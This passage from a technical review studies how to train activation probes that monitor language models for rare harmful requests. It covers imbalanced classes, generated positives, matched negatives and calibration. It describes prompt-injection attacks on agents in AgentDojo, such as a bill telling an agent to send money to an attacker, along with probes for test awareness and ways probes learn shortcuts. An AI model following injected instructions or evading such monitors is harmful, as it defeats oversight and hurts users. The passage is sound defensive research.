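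The table gives the average change from keeping all negatives instead of balancing the classes, for the five probes with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 positives. Recall is at a false-positive rate of 1%. The SMS rows are for probes trained on Enron emails and tested on spam in text messages.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
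| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

On data similar to the training data, extra negatives helped when there were at most ten positives. Most of the gain disappeared with 50 to 150 positives, although recall on MASK improved about as much as before. Some of this decline is expected because a balanced set already contains 50 to 150 negatives at that point. On MASK, the balanced set and the set with extra negatives also become more alike, because with 150 positives the larger set has only 2.3 negatives per positive.

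The fall in recall on text messages suggests that the benefit of extra negatives depends on their source. A probe trained on more Enron emails learns more about ordinary Enron emails, which may help little with text messages.

Tyagi and Heimersheim's results support using more negatives while keeping the total weight of the two classes equal, rather than training on imbalanced data without any correction. The linear and sparse-autoencoder probes used balanced class weights, so a few positives counted as much in the loss as all the negatives together. The probes that compare an activation with two class averages also give both classes equal influence. The attention probe is the only kind for which they describe no such correction, and its AUROC was lower in the imbalanced setting. They report no comparison between weighted and unweighted losses.

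Every test set was half positive and half negative, so the experiments don't measure calibration or precision in real use. If harm were as rare as in the million-request example, higher recall would catch more harmful cases but hardly raise precision.

The test was also easier than real traffic in one respect, because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked. They did this to test whether a probe can read information the model already has. They also picked the five best probes by their test results, which a developer with a handful of positives couldn't do.

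They acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so success on this task doesn't guarantee success with new or complex forms of misalignment. They also probed only one layer of each model. There seems to be no published replication, and related experiments address somewhat different questions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 datasets, with as few as two training examples or with positives making up 5% to 95% of the data, but they did not add thousands of negatives to a fixed handful of positives.

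Methods that work without labels don't seem to benefit from having many negatives. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests such methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. One method reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but it learned from a separate set of easier examples, so the share of safe sequences did not affect it.

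### Probes that need fewer positives

A probe's design affects how many examples it needs. When McKenzie and colleagues varied the size of their training set, the probe that averaged the tokens did best on the smaller sets. The attention probe and a probe that gives high-scoring tokens more weight needed more data to reach their best results.

Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding them to a set of standard methods gave no average improvement, whether data were scarce or classes imbalanced. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that probes built on them outperformed probes on raw activations. Their first recommendation, though, is to add a description of the monitoring task to the model's input and train the probe on the resulting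 activations. This needed less training data, but it requires extra computation for every case checked.

Larger models may also make probing easier. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and probes on the larger models tended to do better with the same number of positives. There were exceptions, such as some text-message probes that did better on the 1.7-billion model than on the 4-billion one.

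### Asking a language model for more

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write additional spam. They started with 1 to 10 real emails. In each step, they gave the model these emails and all those generated so far, and it generated up to five more that were supposed to be realistic and different from the rest. Their program rejected any batch that contained an exact duplicate of any email, ignoring capitalization. In their notation, 2x means the final set has twice as many positives as the real set, so half are generated. At 20x, one positive in 20 is real.

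For the five best probes, a factor of 2x worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, roughly as much as doubling the number of real positives. A figure caption lists 3x as the best factor, but that is based on an average over all 13 probes. Performance fell at 10x and 20x, especially when there were very few real emails to start with.

Results varied widely between the probes in these averages. The sparse-autoencoder probes kept improving up to 20x, and the linear probes improved moderately, with gains tapering off at the highest factors. The probes that rely on class averages became much worse. At 20x, generated emails make up 95% of the positives being averaged, so such a probe mostly detects emails that resemble GPT-4o-mini's. Results on text messages were similar to the overall averages, with some benefit at 3x to 5x and no consistent benefit beyond that.

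The researchers read the generated emails and found that some were very similar to one another, which a check for exact duplicates can't prevent. Class weights don't solve this problem either, because they fix only the total weight of the positives. At 20x, the real emails have a twentieth of that weight. A developer could give each generated example less weight to preserve the real emails' influence, but Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test this.

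Probes trained on generated examples can do worse than probes trained on real ones, even when more generated examples are added. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on up to 590 examples, half of them positive, to detect three properties: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. The tests covered 14 kinds of conversation. Probes trained on real examples of the same kind as the test data reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. With generated examples of that kind, AUROC levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. More examples reduce random error, but they don't remove a systematic difference between generated and real text. *Synthetic Oversampling* (2024) develops a mathematical theory of the bias that such differences introduce.

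A few real examples can improve the generator's output. Checkervarty's probes levelled off at an AUROC up to 0.23 higher when a language model wrote the generation prompts after seeing samples of the same kind as the test data. This is a reason to show the generator any available real positives, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did.

Covering every relevant kind of conversation can matter more than having many examples of each. About ten generated examples of the right kind, including both positives and negatives, typically gave a probe half of its eventual improvement. Examples of other kinds were better substitutes for some properties than for others. When trained on one kind of conversation and tested on generated examples of the others, a probe had an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for following instructions. With examples of mixed kinds, a typical probe needed 22 to reach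 half of its eventual improvement for high-stakes situations and 164 for following instructions. All of these probes were trained with a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations for deciding when to stop. A developer with five positives has no such set, and might need more generated data or get worse results.

The order of the training data can also matter. McKenzie and colleagues got slightly better results by training a probe first on synthetic data and then on examples from the same source as the test data than by mixing the two. The synthetic data helped less as they added more examples from the test data's source.

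Generated positives are hardest to trust for the events that most concern Tyagi and Heimersheim, which involve misbehaviour by highly capable misaligned models. If such a model were the only system able to produce examples of its own misbehaviour, people could not easily check whether they were accurate or varied. A model working at the edge of its abilities might also write the same few examples repeatedly.

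## Choosing the negatives

A probe learns whatever separates its positives from its negatives. If the two come from different sources, they differ in topic, format or length as well as in harm, so a probe can separate them without learning anything about harm. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that extra negatives help when there are very few positives. However, adding more negatives from the same unsuitable source does not remove these other differences.

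### When the source gives away the label

Suppose a developer uses harmful how-to questions as positives and office emails as negatives. For simplicity, let each activation have only two entries. The first, h₁, is 1 if the text asks for something harmful and 0 otherwise. The second, h₂, is 3 for a how-to question and 0 for an email. Every positive then has the activation (1, 3), and every negative has (0, 0).

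Many boundaries separate these two points. A logistic probe with a light penalty on large weights ends up close to the boundary that lies as far as possible from both classes. Up to a scaling factor, its output before the function σ is

z = h₁ + 3h₂ − 5,

and it flags a text if z is above 0. Format counts for three times as much as harm, because format differs more between the two sources. If the developer adds harmless how-to questions to the negatives, the best boundary changes to z = h₁ − 0.5.

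| Text | Activation | z, emails as negatives | z, with harmless questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful how-to question | (1, 3) | 5, flagged | 0.5, flagged |
| Harmless email | (0, 0) | −5, not flagged | −0.5, not flagged |
| Harmless how-to question | (0, 3) | 4, flagged | −0.5, not flagged |
| Harmful email | (1, 0) | −4, missed | 0.5, flagged |

In this idealised case, adding another 10,000 emails would not move the first boundary, but adding a single harmless question would. The new negatives also make the task harder, because the positives are only 0.5 units from the second boundary, compared with about 1.6 units from the first, so random variation in the activations will cause more errors.

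The first probe classifies every harmful question and every harmless email correctly, so a test set drawn from the same two sources would not reveal its fault.

### Evidence from probes for harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar fault in real probes. They took harmful prompts from safety benchmarks and harmless ones from general instruction and question datasets. Their probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was mostly over 95% accurate, so the task hardly required an understanding of harm.

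GPT-4o then replaced the harmful part of each harmful prompt but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Depending on the model and datasets, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased rewrites from two of the benchmarks, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

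The probes also missed harm in unfamiliar forms. After training on one dataset of harmful prompts, they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two others. When prompted directly, the language models correctly classified at least 96% of the harmful prompts in those two datasets, so the probes did not detect information that the models contained.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their experiments don't establish this, because none used the harmless rewrites as training negatives. Some rewrites were also strange. The researchers asked GPT-4o for similar-sounding replacements and gave the example of turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which users are unlikely to ask about.

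Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so identifying which of these datasets a prompt came from was enough to label it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others. On three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The held-out figure pools scores from many separately trained probes, so part of the drop may come from the probes' scores being on different scales.

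The probes flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a held-out collection of instructions, and 17.4% of those from Enron emails, which were also held out. A developer who measured false alarms only on Dolly would greatly underestimate them for email.

A classifier trained on the same activations identified the source dataset 89% of the time. A probe could therefore use the source dataset as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show how much of the drop that shortcut explains. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts in a probe built on a sparse autoencoder, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so he doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the drop. Accuracy also dropped by 12.5 points on five datasets that each contained both classes.

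He tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, balancing the classes and removing the directions that best identified a dataset. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the identifying directions lowered accuracy the most, possibly because those directions overlap with the ones that carry information about harm. None of the remedies added new kinds of negatives.

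Changing the model's input helps somewhat. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the user's message, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. They held out whole datasets and compared the attacks in each with one shared pool of harmless prompts. The instruction raised the probe's AUROC by up to about 4 points. It worked about as well when the classes were called "A" and "B" as when they were called "malicious" and "benign", so the gain did not depend on naming the harm. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

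### Negatives that share the giveaway

The more direct remedy is to collect negatives that share the positives' format, length and setting. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried this with probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Such probes usually learn from benchmark questions as positives and ordinary chats as negatives. One trained this way on Llama-3.1-8B labelled 94.5% of real users' prompts as tests once another model had rewritten them in a benchmark format, and it missed all the test prompts written as conversation.

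She then trained a probe on tests and real use in both formats. The error on rewritten user prompts fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognised all the conversational tests. This is good evidence that the probe had stopped relying on format. But all the real-use prompts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats, so the probe may have learned to recognise typical ShareGPT content instead.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) gives an example from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and hopes the agent will follow them. The probe read the activations of a model that operates websites from screenshots. It separated screens with a malicious banner from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.998. The AUROC was 0.489, about chance, when the clean screens were replaced by screens with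 a banner of the same size, position and colour but with scrambled text. This test had only 20 attacked runs, so the probe may still have been able to tell the banners apart to some extent.

### The prompt-injection study

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) extended this work to six open models and changed the training data as well as the tests. They used AgentDojo, a simulation in which an agent performs tasks in four applications (banking, office work, Slack and travel booking). For each model they collected about 23,000 runs, some with injections in one of six formats and some with none.

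In the usual training data, positives are points in a run where the agent has just read injected text, and negatives are the other points in the attacked runs. Positives therefore tend to occur at particular stages of a conversation and follow longer texts. A classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation's progress and length, and nothing from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the usual test.

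For a stricter test, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with other versions of the same moment in the same task. In one banking task, the agent opens a bill that contains a request to send money to the attacker. The request sits inside a block of text that claims to come from the user. They built four variations:

- The clean twin is the same moment in a run without any injection.
- The look-alike keeps the attacker's formatting but puts a harmless notice inside it, for example that a meeting has moved to Friday.
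- The harmless instruction is an ordinary sentence meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The plain-text attack keeps the attacker's request and drops the formatting, so a probe should flag it.

They added clean twins, look-alikes and all other moments from the clean runs to the training negatives, and added plain-text attacks to the positives. In the applications used for training, this increased the number of negatives by roughly a tenth over the usual data. They did not train any probe on harmless instructions.

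The table gives the median share flagged across the six models. Their own probe also used a different classifier from the standard probe, so the middle column of each group shows that classifier trained on the usual data. The last row covers only the attacks that the agent fell for and uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. The other rows use a threshold of 0.5.

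| Case | Seen applications: standard probe | Seen: new classifier, usual data | Seen: new classifier, matched data | New applications: standard probe | New: new classifier, usual data | New: new classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 59% | 17% | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 95% | 11% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 81% | 33% | 82% | 58% | 15% |
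| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 89% | 58% |
| Successful attacks | 79% | 91% | 95% | 80% | 69% | 82% |

In familiar applications, the probe trained on matched data raised far fewer false alarms and still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. Most of the drop in false alarms came from the data. Changing the classifier reduced false alarms on clean twins from 80% to 59%, and the new data reduced them to 17%. Most of the gain on successful attacks came from changing the classifier.

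The benefit is smaller at a strict threshold. In familiar applications, with the threshold set to flag 1% of normal outputs, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes and the matched probe flagged 2%. In new applications, with the threshold set on each application's own normal traffic, the standard probe stopped 87% of successful attacks and the matched probe stopped 74%. The clean twins mostly score below a threshold set this way, so an operator who uses one may barely notice the fault. At a threshold of 0.5, the standard probe sent 315,000 of every million tool outputs for a second check in simulated traffic from familiar applications with 1% attacks, compared with 74,000 for the matched probe.

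To find out which data mattered, the researchers added each kind separately. All the probes in this comparison used the same layer, so the first row differs slightly from the previous table. The researchers again counted successful attacks at the threshold set on the training applications.

| Training data | Twins flagged, seen | Look-alikes flagged, seen | Harmless instructions flagged, seen | Twins flagged, new | Plain-text attacks caught, new | Successful attacks caught, new |
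|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% | 85% | 39% | 87% | 76% |
| + clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% | 24% | 76% | 91% |
| + as many random moments from clean runs | 45% | 94% | 80% | 33% | 83% | 86% |
| + all moments from clean runs | 26% | 91% | 54% | 26% | 77% | 97% |
| + look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 16% | 60% | 74% |
| + plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% | 38% | 89% | 77% |
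| + twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% | 6% | 56% | 78% |
| All additions | 17% | 11% | 33% | 6% | 58% | 82% |

The comparison between clean twins and random clean moments is the best evidence that the kind of negative matters. Both rows add the same number of harmless examples, but adding twins reduces false alarms on twins by 35 points, while adding random moments reduces them by only 12. Adding twins does little to reduce false alarms on look-alikes, which need their own training examples.

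The training look-alikes all had the same formatting, so they covered only part of the problem. When the researchers put harmless notices into two of the other attack formats, the matched probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. The same classifier trained on the usual data flagged 92%, so the matched probe did better, but it had still partly learned to treat those formats as signs of an attack.

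The new data also improved a simple text classifier that didn't use activations, so the problem isn't specific to probes. The classifier's false-alarm rate on look-alikes in familiar applications fell from 81% to 4%. It is unclear how far the results extend beyond AgentDojo, which reuses the same attacker accounts within an application, so a detector could partly learn those account details. Kale and Vishwanath also did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

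### Finding suitable matches

Editing a positive is often the easiest way to make a matched negative. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses pairs of texts that differ only in the passage that decides the label. In one dataset, both texts in a pair contain the same content but different policy clauses, and the content violates only one of the clauses. A probe therefore can't separate the two texts by recognising harmful content alone.

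Some positives can't be edited. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) matches positive genetic sequences to negatives using an ordered list of criteria, trying the next criterion only when no negative meets the current one. Positives with no match under any criterion stay in the data unpaired. This keeps more positives than requiring a close match would, but the loosely matched and unpaired ones make it easier for the probe to learn shortcuts.

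Related examples also have to be kept together, either all in the training data or all in the test data. In AgentDojo, one clean moment can be the counterpart of several attacks on the same task. Kale and Vishwanath dropped test attacks whose clean counterpart was already in the training data, so that no probe would be tested on a clean moment it had been trained on.

### What hard negatives can cost

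Developers usually include far more hard negatives, such as look-alikes, than traffic contains. This distorts the negative class, much as upsampling distorts the ratio of positives to negatives. An ideally flexible probe would learn the odds

odds of harm at h = π_s/(1−π_s) × f₁(h)/f₀(h),

where π_s is the share of positives in training, and f₁(h) and f₀(h) measure how common the activation h is among the training positives and negatives. If a developer makes some kind of negative k times as common among the negatives as it is in traffic, f₀ is k times too large for that kind, and the learned odds are k times too low.

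Suppose 1% of harmless requests are questions about computer security, and a developer makes them half of the training negatives. The learned odds that a security question is harmful are then 50 times too low. Other harmless requests drop from 99% of the negatives to 50%, so the odds for requests of those kinds are about twice as high as they should be. Together, these shifts lower the odds for security questions about 99-fold relative to the rest, so a harmful security request may rank below less suspicious requests of other kinds. Upsampling positives, by contrast, multiplies all the odds by the same number and leaves an ideal ranking unchanged.

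This has little effect if the probe can easily tell harmful security requests from harmless ones, because their odds will be far apart anyway. It matters more when the two are hard to distinguish, as they may be in an unfamiliar setting. The results on AgentDojo fit this explanation. Matched data barely affected recall on plain-text attacks in familiar applications (97% to 96% with the same classifier), but in new applications recall fell from 89% to 58%. In the separate comparison of data types, adding look-alikes alone reduced it from 87% to 60%.

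A lower threshold may recover some of the lost recall. In new applications, the probe trained on matched data gave lower scores overall, but it ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins slightly more reliably than the same classifier trained on the usual data (an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.82). More varied positives also raised recall. With positives in only one attack format, the matched probes caught 30% to 55% of plain-text attacks in new applications, depending on the model. With all six formats, they caught 51% to 81%.

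A developer can also give each hard negative less weight, or use fewer of them. The probe trained with only the moments from clean runs added caught 97% of successful attacks in new applications, using the threshold set on the training applications. This was more than any other combination in the table. But at a threshold of 0.5, it still flagged 65% of look-alikes in the new applications, so it would suit an application where look-alikes are rare. The data used to judge these choices has to include ordinary traffic, as it did for Gemini's probes.

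### Harmful cases among the negatives

Developers often treat unlabelled traffic as harmless because almost all of it is. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a random sample of 100,000 requests contains ten harmful ones on average. The chance that the sample contains none is about one in 22,000.

Ten positives hidden among the negatives have little influence if the developer balances the class weights, even with only five verified positives. Each verified positive then has a weight of about 10,000 and each negative a weight of 0.5, so the ten hidden positives together have a weight of 5, compared with about 50,000 for the verified ones. A probe flexible enough to fit individual examples might still learn to give some of the hidden positives low scores.

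The hidden positives become a bigger problem when a developer searches unlabelled traffic for hard negatives. Suppose the developer scores the 100,000 requests with an early detector and uses the 100 highest-scoring ones as hard negatives. If eight of the ten harmful requests are among them, 8% of the hard negatives are mislabelled, compared with 0.01% of the whole sample. The probe would then learn to classify the requests it should catch as harmless. Having people check the 100 requests first takes little effort and prevents this.

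Hidden positives can also inflate a measured false-positive rate if the true rate is very low. A detector with 90% recall flags about nine of the ten hidden positives, and each counts as a false alarm. Nine extra false alarms make no practical difference at a true rate of 1%, where there are already about 1,000, but they nearly double the measured rate at a true rate of 0.01%, where there are only about ten. Higher prevalence makes all of these problems worse. If 1% of requests were harmful, the sample would contain about 1,000 hidden positives.

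Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for training on known positives and unlabelled examples without assuming that the unlabelled ones are negative. One approach corrects the training loss. Let L_U be the average loss when every unlabelled example counts as a negative, and L_P the average loss when known positives count as negatives. A share π of the unlabelled examples is positive, so the part of the loss that comes from true negatives is

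L_U − π·L_P.

The developer adds this to the usual loss on the known positives. At a prevalence of one in 10,000 the correction is tiny unless L_P is very large, so ordinary training on a random sample of traffic gives almost the same result. The correction matters more when π is several percent, but then the developer needs a good estimate of π. The correction also assumes that the known positives resemble the hidden ones, which is doubtful when the known positives come from mining, red-teaming or a language model.

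## How the training ratio changes what a score means

Many developers train probes on data that is half positive, or weight the classes as if it were. The probe's scores then suit a service where half of all requests are harmful. If the training data differ from real traffic only in the ratio of the two classes, Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the error in its scores on that traffic.

### Deriving the shift

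As before, let f₁(h) and f₀(h) measure how common an activation h is among positives and among negatives. In traffic with prevalence π,

true odds of harm at h = π/(1−π) × f₁(h)/f₀(h).

Suppose the developer draws positives at random from all positives and negatives at random from all negatives, until positives make up a share π_s of the training data. Within each class, every activation is as common as it was in traffic, so f₁ and f₀ stay the same:

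training odds at h = π_s/(1−π_s) × f₁(h)/f₀(h).

Dividing the second equation by the first removes f₁ and f₀:

training odds = r × true odds, where r = [π_s/(1−π_s)] / [π/(1−π)].

Statisticians call this situation prior shift or label shift. Prevalence changes, but the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. For a balanced training set and a prevalence of one in 10,000, r is 9,999. The table shows the scores an otherwise perfect probe would give.

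| True probability of harm | Score after balanced training |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.09 |
| 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0.9991 |
| 50% | 0.9999 |

A request that scores 0.5 has a chance of being harmful equal to the prevalence, and one that scores 0.99 is harmless 99 times out of 100. The same factor separates the two precision figures for the million-request example, where the odds that an alarm was right were 90 to 1 on the balanced test set and 90 to 9,999 in traffic.

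Multiplying all the odds by the same number doesn't change their ranking, so the AUROC and the recall at any given false-positive rate stay the same.

Class weights shift the scores in the same way as resampling. Suppose a share p of the training examples at some activation are positive, and the developer gives each positive a weight of k. If the probe's score there is q, the average loss is

−k·p·log q − (1−p)·log(1−q),

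which is lowest when q/(1−q) = k·p/(1−p). The odds are k times what they would be without weights. With five positives, 1,750 negatives and balanced weights, k is 350. Discarding all but five negatives would multiply the odds by the same factor.

### Why only the intercept moves

A logistic probe models the logarithm of the odds as w·h + b. If this model is correct for traffic, then

log(training odds) = w·h + b + log r.

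Training on rebalanced data should therefore give the same weights w, apart from random error, but raise the constant b by log r, which is 9.2 in the example.

Epidemiologists rely on this result in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with a sample of people who don't. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended the same design to political scientists. Their dataset on wars had 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in a given year, and only 1,042 of them were at war. They argue that researchers could leave out nearly 300,000 of the peaceful observations with little effect on their conclusions, as long as they correct for the sampling.

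The result requires random selection within each class and a model of the right form. If the true log odds are not a linear function of the activation, the fitted weights are only an approximation, which depends on the training ratio. As King and Zeng explain, the information an example provides about the weights depends on p(1−p), which is largest when the predicted probability p is 0.5. After balanced training, requests that score near 0.5 have a true probability near one in 10,000, and these requests have the most influence on the fit. But an operator who flags only the most suspicious 0.05% of traffic needs the probe to be accurate for requests much more suspicious than these.

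### Evidence from clinical prediction

Most of the evidence on rebalancing comes from medicine, where doctors use predicted risks to choose treatments. Researchers there often rebalance because a model trained on rare events may give no patient a risk above 50%, so it flags nobody at a threshold of 0.5 and seems useless.

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested this practice in simulations with logistic regression. Their 24 scenarios differed in the share of events (1%, 10% or 30%), the number of predictors (3 to 24) and the size of the training set (2,500 or 5,000). For each scenario, they generated 2,000 training sets and fitted models to each original set and to three balanced versions of it, made by discarding non-events, copying events at random, or using SMOTE, which interpolates between events.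 They tested all models on 100,000 new cases with the original share of events.

The main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to a model's log odds to make its predictions right on average. A negative value means the predictions are too high. If rebalancing only shifts the constant b, the calibration intercept should be −log r.

| Share of events | −log r | Median calibration intercept after rebalancing |
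|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

The medians for models trained on the original data were between −0.05 and 0.03. Rebalancing never raised the median AUROC. Discarding non-events often lowered it, especially when events were rare, the training set was small or there were many predictors. At a 1% share of events and a threshold of 0.5, the models trained on the original data typically caught no events. When their threshold was lowered to the share of events, they balanced recall and false alarms similarly to the rebalanced models.

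The same researchers also predicted which ovarian tumours were malignant, using data on 3,369 women. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing. The rebalanced models had calibration intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50, and the class ratio alone would give −1.44.

This error could lead to unnecessary surgery. A doctor who refers women for surgery at a predicted risk of 30% accepts at most 2.3 false alarms for each true case. But a score of 0.3 from a rebalanced model corresponds to a true risk of about 9%, or roughly ten false alarms for each true case. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the models' net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by the odds at the threshold. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so referring nobody would have been better.

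Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the simulations to more flexible models. They trained six algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines, on data without rebalancing and on data rebalanced in four ways. The 18 scenarios varied the event share (50%, 20% or 2%), the number of predictors (8 or 16) and the sample size (half, equal to or twice the recommended size). In every scenario, models trained without rebalancing were at least as well calibrated as the rebalanced ones. Rebalanced models overestimated risk, and recalibrating them did not always solve the problem. Recalibration would have worked every time if rebalancing had only multiplied all the odds by the same number, so rebalancing must have distorted some models in other ways too.

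Results on real patients are similar. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets with data from 605,842 patients and event shares from 1.85% to 35%. They changed only the class ratio of the training data. Balancing the classes lowered the AUROC by 0.002 when they copied events, 0.004 when they discarded non-events and 0.01 when they used SMOTE. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. For comparison, 7.4% of the hospital patients in the sepsis dataset died, and predicting a 7.4% risk for each of them would give a Brier score of 0.069.

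Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that rebalancing followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if rebalancing improves the ranking, which it did not do in their tests. It might still improve the ranking for probes, because probes have far more predictors than the tested models, which had at most 24. The clinical studies also did not test events rarer than 1%, although the researchers see no reason why the miscalibration would disappear at lower rates.

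### When the examples within a class change

The derivation assumes that f₁ and f₀ are the same in training as in traffic. King and Zeng show how this can fail with a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without liver cancer. The patients also sought medical care, found the right specialist and had the right tests, so apparent signs of cancer may really be signs of good access to care. Comparing the patients with people who had the same tests and turned out to be healthy would solve this, but the results would apply only to people who get tested. A developer who compares red-team prompts with ordinary traffic has a similar problem, and matched negatives are a similar solution.

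Let g₁(h) and g₀(h) measure how common an activation is among the training positives and negatives. Then

log(training odds) = log(true odds) + log r + log[g₁(h)/f₁(h)] − log[g₀(h)/f₀(h)].

The last two terms depend on h, so adjusting the constant b can't remove them.

For mined positives, g₁/f₁ depends on which positives the early detector tends to select. Suppose it is more likely to select positives whose activations h lie further along some direction v, with probability proportional to e^(v·h). Then log[g₁(h)/f₁(h)] is v·h plus a constant, and the new probe learns the weights w + v instead of w. Its ranking therefore gives extra importance to whatever the early detector already selected for.

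In the earlier mining example, traffic contained two equally common kinds of harmful request, but mining found 800 of the first kind and 50 of the second. The first kind makes up 94% of the training positives instead of 50%, so its odds are 1.9 times too high, and the odds for the second kind are 8.5 times too low. These errors are in addition to the factor r, so they would remain after a perfect correction for the class ratio. Requests of the second kind would still rank behind equally suspicious requests of the first kind. Hard negatives that are too common in training have a comparable effect through g₀.

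Synthetic positives change g₁ less predictably, because nobody knows exactly how a generator's text differs from real harmful requests. In SMOTE, a simple case, the interpolated examples tend to lie closer together than real ones, which can make the classes look easier to separate than they are. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, models trained with SMOTE gave predictions that were too extreme as well as too high on average.

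Synthetic data can also bring a model's weights closer to their correct values. In *Fill In The Gaps*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024) fitted a model to 300 points drawn from a logistic curve with an intercept of −1 and a slope of 2. The fitted model had an intercept of −0.06 and a slope of 1.13. They found two ranges of scores where its predictions were inaccurate, added synthetic points there and refitted it, which brought it close to the true curve. They then used a language model to do the same for text classifiers and reduced calibration error by up to 33% on average. The method needs enough real labelled data to find where the scores are wrong, which a developer with five positives doesn't have.

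### Perfect separation

A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B's 8,192-dimensional activations can perfectly separate up to 8,193 examples, whatever their labels, unless the activations happen to line up in some special way. Even the training set of McKenzie and colleagues, with about 8,000 messages, is below this limit.

Once w and b separate the classes, scaling them up keeps lowering the loss. Without a penalty on large weights, the loss has no minimum, and the size of the scores depends on when training stops. A score of 0.999999 is then a poor guide to how often similar requests are harmful.

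Class weights also lose much of their influence. Suppose the nearest positive has log odds of a and the nearest negative has log odds of −a, with a large. Giving positives a weight of k adds some amount β to all log odds. The loss from these two examples is then approximately

k·e^(−(a+β)) + e^(−(a−β)),

which is lowest when β = ½·log k. For a weight of 350, β is 2.9, half of the 5.9 that the ordinary derivation gives. This shift also matters less and less as training continues and a grows. When a is 10, it moves the boundary 29% of the way from the midpoint to the nearest negative. When a is 30, it moves the boundary only 10% of the way.

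Adjusting for the class ratio can't fix saturated scores. If a harmless request gets log odds of 30, subtracting 9.2 leaves 20.8, which is still a probability of harm above 0.999999.

This also happened with far fewer dimensions in one of the scenarios tested by van den Goorbergh and colleagues. The scenario had 24 predictors and 2,500 cases, 1% of them events, so discarding non-events to balance the classes left about 25 of each. Ordinary logistic regression often failed to converge because the classes were separable, and refitting the intercept on the original data did not repair the predictions. Models with a penalty on the squared weights did not have this problem.

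A penalty on large weights keeps the scores from saturating, but they will still be too extreme if the penalty is too light, and too close to the average if it is too heavy. Stopping training early also limits the size of the weights. McKenzie and colleagues trained for at most 200 passes through the training data, with a rule for stopping sooner.

### Bias from having few positives

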